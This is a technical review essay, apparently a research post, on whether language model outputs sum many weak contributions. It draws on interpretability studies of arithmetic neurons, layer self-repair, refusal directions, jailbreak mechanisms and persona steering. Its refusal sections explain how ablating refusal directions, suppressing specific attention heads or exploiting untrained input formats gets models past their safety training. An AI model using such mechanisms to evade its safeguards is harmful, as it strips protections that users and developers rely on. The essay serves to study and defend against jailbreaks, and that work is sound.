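Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) examined how four open models answer short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, the answer emerges in the MLP layers in the second half of the model. Keeping only about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of those layers preserved most of the model's performance.

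Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a particular remainder on division, or has a particular digit in a particular place. Many rules each slightly raise the logit of the answer, 158, though no single rule identifies it. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

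Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95% to about 66%. The researchers say accuracy did not fall further because some rules do not respond to some of the prompts they should cover, and because other rules still support the answer.

In a comparison of 50 prompts that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more relevant rules on average, but those rules' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower. The difference was small, but it is expected if the output is a sum, because the result then depends on the total contribution rather than the number of rules.

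These results are the closest match to the size claim so far in a language model. Llama3-70B, a fairly large model, gave similar results. A follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), studied smaller Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found that many of the same neurons handle sums whether they are written as symbols, word problems or Python code.

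Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format but wrong when written as plain symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With at most 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Changing a few hundred neurons together can therefore correct an answer, though the experiment does not show that the individual changes were small.

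It is less clear whether the rules work separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports preliminary evidence from Llama 3 8B that the rule neurons belong to larger circuits for units, tens and hundreds. If so, the activations of neurons in the same circuit may rise and fall together. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the bag of heuristics to comparing quantities, but it defines the rules from the task instead of from neurons, so it does not settle whether the rules work separately.

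The rules also share their inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found that three attention heads in Llama3-8B matter for all four arithmetic operations. One copies the first number to the final position, one copies the operator and one copies the second number. Thousands of neurons then use these copies as input. If an attacker could change the copy of 226, every rule that depends on the first number would respond to the wrong number, and the many small shifts in the logits would all have the same cause.

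### Losing one part and pushing many

Chughtai and colleagues say that summing several contributions makes factual recall "significantly more robust". According to the additive account, models are easy to attack because they sum contributions. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of disturbance.

Suppose 20 rules each add 0.2 to the log-odds of the right answer over a rival, and 20 others each subtract 0.1. The right answer leads by $4 - 2 = 2$. Deleting any one of its supporting rules leaves a lead of 1.8, and deleting five leaves 1. But if an attacker moves all 40 contributions by 0.06 towards the rival, the lead falls by 2.4 and the answer changes.

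Chughtai and colleagues mean that the combined mechanisms give the right answer more reliably than any one of them alone. They did not test what happens when someone shifts all their contributions in the same direction.

In an experiment closer to an attack, Nikankin and colleagues worked out which rules should support the answer to each prompt and removed some of those rules' neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. Removing the same number of randomly chosen rule neurons reduced accuracy far less. So the choice of neurons matters much more than the number, as the additive account predicts.

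However, they switched neurons off completely, whereas the additive account is about slight shifts. They also edited the neurons directly, but a real attacker has to find text that produces the right changes, and such text may not exist for every combination of neurons.

### Later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one contribution often doesn't lower the answer's logit by exactly that contribution, as it would if contributions were independent. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt.

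When they did this to an attention layer that strongly supported the answer, a later attention layer often increased its own support. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. Together, these effects restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, where they were strongest. Researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this compensation, but this model was trained without it.

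Compensation weakens an attack, but the contributions may still add up. McGrath and colleagues describe the effects as approximately linear. If later layers undo 70% of every shift, ten shifts of 0.5 lower the logit by 1.5 instead of 5, so the attacker needs shifts about three times as large to get the same drop. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers changed one layer at a time and did not measure how the model responds to many changes at once.

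Rushing and Nanda repeated the test with single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, removing a head that had supported the right answer improved the model's prediction.

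A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one particular head replaced at least 10% of that head's contribution in over 40% of the cases studied. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so an attacker who measured each head's contribution on one prompt could badly misjudge the effect of changing the same heads on another.

Layers also counteract each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, especially in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, whereas independent contributions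 would give a value close to 0. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

To check that one layer was responding to the other, the researchers scaled a layer's contribution up and down before passing it on. The next layer opposed a larger contribution more strongly and a smaller one less. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also treated different directions differently. If a small change $\Delta$ lies along a direction with response $\lambda$, then after the next layer the change is roughly

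$$(1 + \lambda)\,\Delta.$$

For the directions that mattered most in the previous layer's output, $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5. The next layer cancels a push along a direction with $\lambda$ near −1 and increases one along a direction with $\lambda$ near 0.5 by about half. An attacker would do best to use directions that the next layer reinforces.

Patrawala and colleagues say that their finding complicates the additive view of the residual stream. The residual stream is still a sum, because the reversals are terms in it. But the finding counts against the claim that the contributions are independent, and it makes a single layer's contributions a poor guide to what reaches the output. The reversals also start to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than doubled. Two pushes that the next layer would mostly cancel if each came alone could then have a larger effect together than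 the sum of their separate effects.

### Normalisation and attention

The scale $S$ connects all the terms, because removing one component changes the length of the residual stream and therefore rescales the rest. Rushing and Nanda show that if a head's direct effect changes by $\Delta d$ and nothing downstream reacts except the final normalisation, the logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

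where $S'$ is the new scale. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution. In the researchers' measurements, this effect made up for around 30% of a head's contribution on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication.

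This matters less for an attacker than for someone measuring contributions. The final normalisation divides every token's logit by the same number, so it can change the model's confidence but not which token ranks highest (apart from the effect of the constant that some models add). But each layer also normalises its own input, and a change of scale there can alter what the layer computes.

Attention is a more serious departure from addition because each head multiplies information from earlier tokens by weights that depend on the prompt, then sums the results. Suppose a token's information would add 1 logit at full weight, and a head gives it a weight of 0.2, so it contributes 0.2 logits. Doubling either the weight or the information adds 0.2 logits. Doubling both adds 0.6, rather than the 0.4 expected if the two effects were additive.

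Chughtai and colleagues saw some gating of this kind in factual recall. One subject head paid more attention to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city. They found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and considered the mechanism relatively unimportant for their prompts. Those prompts were very short, though, and attention has more to select from in longer ones.

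### Less independence in a larger model

In Pythia-2.8B, relation heads raised the scores of much the same sports whichever athlete the prompt named. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it took information only from the words "plays the sport of". When they stopped those words from receiving information about the athlete, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every athlete.

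Information about the athlete had evidently reached the relation tokens before this head read them. Its contribution therefore depended on both parts of the prompt, and changing the athlete's name would affect relation heads as well as subject heads. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits in general. They compared only two models, both small by current standards, so their evidence gives little indication of how much contributions depend on one another in the models people now use.

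## Is refusal one strong mechanism or many weak ones?

Arditi and colleagues turned off refusal in 13 open chat models by removing a single direction from each model's residual stream. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Hundreds of neurons contribute to a language model's arithmetic, but refusal seems to depend on one direction, which looks like evidence against the additive account.

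### Finding and removing the refusal direction

To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its activations on the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, just before the model starts its reply. At each layer and token position, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

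This gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. They tried the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

Let $\hat r$ be the chosen direction scaled to length 1. To remove it, they changed the activations $x$ at every layer and every token to

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r,$$

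which leaves nothing along $\hat r$. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and their refusals now fell sharply. The researchers also tried the reverse, adding $r$ to the activations at one layer while the models answered harmless requests. The models then refused these too. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

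However, the switch worked less well in some settings. On another set of 159 harmful requests, a permanent version of the same change had an attack success rate of 79% in Qwen 7B. In Llama-2 7B, the rate was 80% without the model's default system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) but only 23% with it. In Llama-2 70B, it was 63% without the prompt and 4% with it. Llama-2 can evidently still refuse without this direction when given a system prompt that encourages refusal.

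### A switch or a tally?

The strength of the refusal direction is itself a sum. If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the vectors that the components have added to the residual stream so far, then

$$\hat r \cdot x = \hat r \cdot C_1 + \hat r \cdot C_2 + \dots + \hat r \cdot C_n.$$

Removing the refusal direction at every layer sets every component's contribution along it to zero. The effect is the same whether one component had contributed 10 units or a thousand had contributed 0.01 each. Refusal may therefore depend on the sum of many contributions along this direction, but we can't tell from this experiment how many there are.

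The same is true of any answer a language model gives. Erasing the one direction in the final residual stream that separates "158" from a rival answer would make the model equally likely to give either, even though hundreds of neurons had contributed to the difference. The erasure takes effect after their contributions have been added together.

Someone who can only write a prompt has to change the contributions to the refusal direction, because they can't erase the direction itself. The additive account therefore depends on how many components write to the direction and how large each contribution is.

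### Which heads write to the direction?

Arditi and colleagues measured these contributions in Qwen 1.8B Chat, where they had tested one adversarial string. They picked the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Adding the string sharply reduced these heads' output along that direction. It also shifted their attention to the string and away from the harmful instruction, which normally supplies most of their information.

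A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to the string leaves less for the instruction. If the string draws attention away from the instruction in all eight heads, their contributions all fall for the same reason. That would fit the attack claim, but not the claim that the contributions are independent.

Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined many more heads in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They traced the refusal direction back through the earlier layers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B and scored each head's contribution on harmless requests, harmful requests that the models refused, and successful jailbreak versions of those harmful requests. Successful jailbreaks were rare, so about 10,000 attempts produced only 176 usable pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

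In the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, 118 of 416 heads clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. For 21 of these heads, mostly in the earliest layers, the jailbreaks lowered the contribution to refusal. They raised it for 17 others, including some in the middle layers, and left it about the same for the remaining 80.

To test whether the lowered heads mattered, the researchers pushed these heads' outputs away from refusal on harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Pushing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95% in Llama-3-8B and to 82% in Llama-2-7B. Pushing 21 random heads in Llama-3-8B raised it to only 4%.

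Attack success rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off as the number of pushed heads increased. A sum would produce this S-shaped curve. Suppose that the margins in favour of refusal average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and that each pushed head lowers the margin by 0.7. Pushing two heads would then flip 0.5% of requests from refusal to compliance, four would flip 12%, six would flip 58% and eight would flip 95%. Other mechanisms with a threshold would give a similar curve, so its shape is only weak evidence for a sum.

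Eight heads are too many to be a single switch but far fewer than thousands of weak terms. In the example, each head accounts for about a sixth of the typical margin. The experiment may make the heads look more powerful than they are, because the researchers changed their outputs by a chosen amount instead of reproducing the change a real attack causes, which could be smaller or larger. They say that lowering these outputs is enough to cause a jailbreak, but they don't claim that every jailbreak works this way.

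### More than one direction

Refusal also involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed. They looked for whole sets of such directions, of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

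where the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to one another. Such a set is called a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams have more room for separate directions.

Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it often became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing one direction hardly changes how strongly the others appear at any layer, and found several directions that met it. Removing any one of these alone caused jailbreaks far more often than removing a random direction, though the effect was weaker for directions found later in the search.

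In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions steadily increased the attack success rate. Removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the original refusal direction, though each further removal added less. Wollschläger and colleagues describe the gains as additive, but the change in the log-odds of refusal would test that better than the attack success rate does.

Even if refusal has several separate parts, removing one can disable it when the total refusal signal is only slightly above the threshold for refusing. Suppose a model refuses when the total exceeds 5, and three parts contribute 2 each. The total is 6, and removing any one part reduces it to 4, so the model no longer refuses. In this case the sum claim would hold, but the size claim would fail because the sum has a few large terms.

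*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks the model can't do and of requests that lack necessary details. Each kind had its own direction, though the safety-related directions were more alike. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and wrongly refusing harmless requests. Results from sparse autoencoders suggest this is because the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features mainly affect the style of each refusal. Refusals with different directions can therefore depend on the same mechanism.

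### Features that switch on when others are removed

A model may also have parts that do nothing until other parts fail. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that cause refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with features that point along the refusal direction and discarded those that made little difference. Removing the remaining features produced harmful answers to 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

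Across all prompts, this gave 2,538 features for Gemma and 110 for Llama. The counts are not comparable, because the researchers considered up to 200 features per layer in Gemma but only 10 in Llama, which produced nonsense when more were removed. Some features concerned harm and violence, but most seemed to concern programming or punctuation.

Prakash and colleagues found that 1,656 of these features in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on the prompts where they supposedly mattered. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect. But when the researchers left those features in place and removed only the others, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. They concluded that removing the active features had caused the inactive ones to switch on and restore refusal.

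This is the same kind of compensation that McGrath and colleagues found in factual recall, and it is strong evidence against the independence claim for refusal. A dormant feature contributes nothing in the intact model but a lot once other features are removed. Adding up the contributions in the intact model would therefore underestimate how much an attacker has to overcome.

### Three features, four failed interventions

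In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse jailbreaks by removing features that appeared during an attack. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but describe an MLP layer's computation as a sum of a few features. They then built attribution graphs from the transcoders to map how the active features influence one another on a particular prompt.

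They compared each of 30 attack prompts with a harmless prompt on Llama-2-7B-chat. Only four attacks succeeded, and all four moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. For each of these, the researchers found the features that were active under attack but had no match in the harmless prompt's graph, and switched off the three strongest. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases, although they write in their abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness.

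They offer several explanations:

- The attack's effect may be spread over many features. By their estimate, the three strongest made up only 15% of the total activation of the features that had appeared.
- The strongest features may not be the ones that matter, because a feature can be very active and still have little influence on the answer.
- Other features may have become more active to compensate, which they say they saw in a preliminary analysis.
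- The graphs may not accurately show what causes what inside the model.

Only the first explanation supports the additive account, and it can't explain all four cases. In one case, the graph showed only three new features, and the model still complied after the researchers switched off all three. The relevant changes must have been elsewhere, and could easily have been in later layers, because the graphs covered only early ones.

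Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones is also a problem, because a feature that is active only on the harmful ones may simply represent the harmful topic. Removing that feature would probably not restore refusal. Comparing the successful attack with a refused version of the same request, as Yin and colleagues did, would make it easier to find what the attack changed.

### Building in spare parts

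Developers can train a model so that its refusals don't depend on any single direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls ordinary refusal "fail-open" because losing one part leads the model to comply. In four ordinary models, removing the refusal direction sharply raised attack success. Six kinds of jailbreak also weakened this direction by up to 83%.

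Their alternative trains the model in rounds. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal, remove it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse anyway. After ten rounds with Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions raised attack success on harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a second version, where each round removed only the newest direction, removing all ten raised it from 0% to 97%. Both versions had several directions that could cause refusal, but only the first had learned to refuse without them.

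The 1% figure mainly shows that the training worked on new requests, because the last round teaches the model to refuse with all ten directions removed. Directions six to ten were barely active on harmful requests, so the model doesn't really have ten parallel refusal signals. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught it to refuse in some other way, perhaps one that no single direction captures.

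The jailbreak results are better evidence that redundancy helps. In Llama3-8B, the average success rate of the six jailbreaks fell from 10.9% to 0.5%. The model still answered 92% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98%. Across five models, the jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% under the best competing method, a gap too small to show a clear difference. One jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma2-9B.

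The attacks lowered all five active directions in Llama3-8B together, by between 10% and 58%, but refusal usually survived. A sum with a large enough margin would also survive these cuts. Suppose again that refusal requires a total above 5, but five parts now contribute 6 each. Any one of them is enough, and cutting all five by 58% still leaves a total of 12.6. So a model can have this kind of redundancy and still sum its contributions. Ordinary models may be easy to jailbreak partly because they sum contributions, but also because their refusals have thin margins.

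### Three ways refusal can fail

A jailbreak could make a model comply in three different ways. Let $R$ be the sum of the contributions towards refusal and $C$ the sum of those towards compliance. The model refuses when the margin $m = R - C$ is positive.

| Refusal is | Does the model register the harm? | Contributions towards refusal | Contributions towards compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | Yes | Stay strong | Grow until they exceed $R$ |
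| Suppressed | Yes | Fall, because something inside the model holds them down | Need not change |
| Never triggered | No, or barely | Hardly arise | Need not change |

All three make the margin negative, and a person who sees only the reply can't tell them apart. Only some of them involve many small shifts.

### Outweighed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks, one of which is "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to be safe and to follow instructions, and a prompt can set these aims against each other (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, 2025). The most natural reading is that the model's tendency to refuse remains, but the prompt produces a stronger tendency to comply.

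The additive account should fit best here. Several modest pressures to comply could together exceed $R$, even if none would be enough alone and none affects the refusal mechanism. But there is little direct evidence that this happens. Mehrbod and colleagues searched Llama-2-7B-chat for the connections that lead it to comply with jailbreaks. The most important components took information from the system prompt, the harmful request and the adversarial string at once, which they interpret as support for competing objectives. But this shows only that the components receive information from all three, not that they weigh it against each other.

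They also removed about 5% of the model's connections (roughly 80,000) while it chose the first token of its reply. The model then refused 80% of the jailbreaks in a general set of harmful requests, compared with 30% when they started the reply with a random token. For requests about hacking and theft, the figures were 48% and 28%. But the altered model gave almost the same output whatever the prompt, so it may have refused because the removal had damaged it.

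Most measured jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction, but this could result from either suppression or outweighing, because a component that favours compliance may write a negative amount along that direction. Suppose the direction's strength falls from 10 to 2. The positive contributions may have fallen by 8, which would be suppression, or they may be unchanged while negative contributions totalling 8 outweigh most of them. Researchers would need to list the positive and negative contributions separately to tell which happened.

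Yin and colleagues divided each attention head's output among the tokens it came from. The words of the harmful request had much the same effect on the heads that the attack lowered as on those it strengthened. The attack's added words lowered the first group by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the second by about the same amount. A head can therefore look suppressed overall because the contributions from the attacker's words outweigh the others in the sum.

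### Suppressed

Refusal can also fail when the model has detected the harm. *Minionese* (2026), which examines safety in many languages, describes evidence for this from Zhao and colleagues (2025). They found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the formatting tokens that follow. Changing each one separately had different effects. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

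The heads that stay active under attack support the same conclusion. Yin and colleagues built a detector that flags harmful prompts using only the model's internal activations, without further training. On ten sets of prompts, the detector scored 0.89 out of 1 for Llama-3-8B, while using the model's own refusals as the detector scored 0.80. On one set of adversarial prompts, the detector scored 0.98 for Gemma-2B and the model's refusals scored 0.27. Gemma-2B often complied even though its activations contained the information needed to refuse.

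Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for what holds refusal down. They searched the transcoder features of five small open models for ones that support refusal and then measured how strongly other active features inhibit them. For a safety feature $f$ and prompt $P$, the total inhibition is

$$\gamma_f(P) = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\,\bar a_s(P),$$

where $s$ ranges over the active features that inhibit $f$, $\bar a_s(P)$ is the average activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to f}$ is the strength of its connection to $f$. So suppression is a sum too, though it may consist of many small terms or a few large ones.

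They then used an automated attack to reword refused requests, without changing their meaning, until three of the models complied. Of the 30 safety features they list, 20 became less active in the successful versions, and the inhibition rose for 19 of them. The most affected feature lost 80% of its activation as its inhibition quadrupled. Other safety features became more active. In Gemma-3-4B, these included the one whose removal caused the most jailbreaks, so an attack does not necessarily reduce the activity of the feature that matters most.

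Swain and Dutta tested the inhibition directly by strengthening the features that inhibit a safety feature while leaving the refused prompts unchanged. Doubling these features flipped 9% of refusals, quadrupling them flipped 18%, and multiplying them by eight flipped 29%. Multiplying random features by eight flipped 5%. In real jailbreaks, inhibition of the most affected features rose by a factor of about two to four, so suppressing one feature probably explains only part of why jailbreaks succeed.

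Removing one safety feature had a much larger effect, flipping up to 82.5% of refusals on prompts where the feature was active. Yet restoring one feature in a successful jailbreak rarely brought refusal back. A sum can explain this difference. Suppose refusal requires a total above 9 and five features contribute 2 each. Removing one reduces the total from 10 to 8, so the model complies. If a jailbreak halves all five, the total is 5, and restoring one feature raises it only to 6. The jailbreak shifts several contributions together, which fits the attack claim, but each feature is too large relative to the margin to count as weak.

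Different jailbreaks may have more in common than we would expect if each relied on separate contributions. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured the shift in a model's activations caused by each of many types of jailbreak. In four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, the shifts from different types were quite similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting the shift for one type also blocked many jailbreaks of other types, even when one was readable text and the other near-gibberish. Either the attacks act on the same few components, or they change different components that contribute to the same sum.

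Ball and colleagues also found that effective jailbreaks usually make a request look less harmful to the model, which seems to conflict with the findings of Zhao and colleagues. The two groups may be measuring different things. Ball and colleagues calculated their harmfulness direction from activations on harmful and harmless requests, much as Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction. Adding it also caused refusals, so it could include part of the refusal signal. A larger drop in apparent harmfulness did not clearly make a jailbreak more effective. Removing the harmfulness direction from the shifts left them nearly as similar to each other as before, so these attacks must have something besides harmfulness in common.

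### Never triggered

The other cause Wei and colleagues identify is "mismatched generalization". A model may be able to read a kind of input that its safety training did not cover, such as encoded text. It can then interpret the request without activating the features that normally lead to refusal. Because $R$ never becomes large, the attack does not need to suppress refusal or outweigh it with pressure to comply.

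The additive account fits this failure worst. Even if a refusal normally consists of a thousand small contributions, one gap in what the model recognises as harmful can leave all of them near zero, because they all depend on that recognition. An attacker who finds an input that the safety training missed therefore doesn't need to shift the contributions one by one.

Swain and Dutta suggest a way to tell whether an attack suppresses refusal or never triggers it. A safety feature can be inactive because nothing in the input activates it, or because other features inhibit it when the input would otherwise activate it. In their experiments, safety features usually became less active when inhibition rose, which points to suppression. But their attack reworded requests in ordinary language, where a model's safety training should mostly apply. Ball and colleagues left out jailbreaks that use encoded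 text, so their finding that different attacks shift a model in similar ways may not extend to the attacks most likely to leave refusal untriggered.

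## Do separate pressures in a prompt add up?

A prompt can push a model towards an answer in several ways at once, such as through an instruction, a few worked examples and word choice. If the output is a sum of largely independent contributions, each of these pressures should shift the log-odds of that answer by the same amount whether or not the others are present. Researchers can test this prediction without knowing which heads or neurons are involved.

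### Steady pressure, sudden change

Equal additions to the log-odds have very unequal effects on the probability. If $L$ is the log-odds of an answer, its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

Suppose an unwanted answer starts with log-odds of −6, and each sentence that someone adds to the prompt raises them by 1.

| Sentences added | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
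| Probability | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The first two sentences raise the probability by less than two percentage points, while the fifth and sixth raise it by 38. The probability follows an S-shaped curve as the number of sentences increases. Someone who saw only the replies would think that the model's behavior had barely changed at first and then changed suddenly, even though every sentence had the same effect on the log-odds. But the shape of the curve is only weak evidence for a sum, as it was with the attention heads that Yin and colleagues pushed.

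Effects that add exactly in log-odds can also look non-additive in percentages. Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time, and either of two changes to the prompt raises this to 10%. Each change multiplies the odds by 11, so if their effects add in log-odds, both together raise compliance to 55%. Adding the percentage-point increases would predict only 19%, so the changes would seem to strengthen each other. If the model had instead started at 50% and each change alone had raised this to 90%, both together would give 99%, and the second change would seem to do very little. A test of additivity therefore needs the log-odds with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

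### Taking a prompt apart

Deleting parts of a prompt is one way to measure what each part contributes. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a method that deletes random sets of sentences from a text and measures how likely the model still is to give its original response. The method then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of that response by adding up one weight for each remaining sentence. Its predictions are often quite accurate. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to fit the weights for a text of 98 sentences.

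So few deletions are enough because a handful of sentences usually accounts for the response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) relies on the same fact. This supports the claim that contributions add up, but not the claim that each one is small, since a few large contributions make up most of the sum.

Single words are less independent than whole sentences. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. Neither word suggests this meaning alone, so no sum of their separate effects can produce it. *SPEX* (2025) points out that methods that score each part of an input separately miss such interactions. However, *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that when a large group of parts has a strong joint effect, smaller groups within it usually matter too. A sum of simpler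 effects can then partly approximate the right answer.

### Examples and steering

The most detailed test of additivity combines two different kinds of pressure. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) put examples of a behaviour in the prompt while steering the model's activations towards or away from that behaviour.

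They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would say a particular statement. The researchers showed the model up to 128 questions answered as someone with the persona would, then asked a new one and measured the probability of the persona's answer. To steer the model, they took the difference between its average activations on contrasting answers and added it at one layer with a chosen strength. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in much the same way.

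Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer is

$$L = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The constant $b$ gives the log-odds with no examples and no steering, $a$ gives the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how the effect of the examples grows. The formula has no term that depends on both $m$ and $N$, so steering shifts the log-odds equally however many examples there are.

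The researchers derive this from Bayes' rule, under which independent evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis and so adds to its log-odds. They treat the examples as evidence that the persona is the right one to adopt, and steering as a change to the prior odds. The steering term also follows from algebra. If the model computes the log-odds as $w \cdot v$ plus a constant, where $v$ is its activations, then adding $m$ times a direction $d$ to $v$ changes the log-odds by $m\,(w \cdot d)$, whatever $v$ was.

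To see what the formula predicts, take $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. These are made-up values, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Examples | No steering | Steering of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |

Four examples or one unit of steering raises the probability to only 12%, but together they raise it to 50%. The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

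$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With the same values, this tipping point is 16 examples without steering, 4 with a steering strength of 1, and 36 with a steering strength of −1.

For each persona, the researchers fitted the four constants to average probabilities at 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. They repeatedly left out a few neighbouring strengths and used the formula to predict the missing results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the tipping points. The table shows the results for other models and tasks.

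| Model and task | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | Not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already tended to show | 0.87 | Not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, swapped labels for financial news | 0.96 | Not given |

This is good evidence that two separate pressures roughly add in log-odds, but the correlations make it look more conclusive than it is. Most of the strengths the researchers left out of the fit lay between ones they included. The probabilities also rise from near 0 to near 1 in most of the data, so a formula that combined the pressures slightly wrongly could still correlate strongly with them. A stricter test would add a term for the product of steering and examples and check whether it improved the predictions.

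The averages could also hide sudden changes, because each one combines 100 random sequences of examples. If the model switched abruptly in every sequence, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than individual results.

Additivity also fails when the steering is too strong. For three personas, the formula held for strengths between −3 and 3, and for the other two only between −1.5 and 1.5. Outside these ranges, the probability drifted towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on behaviour.

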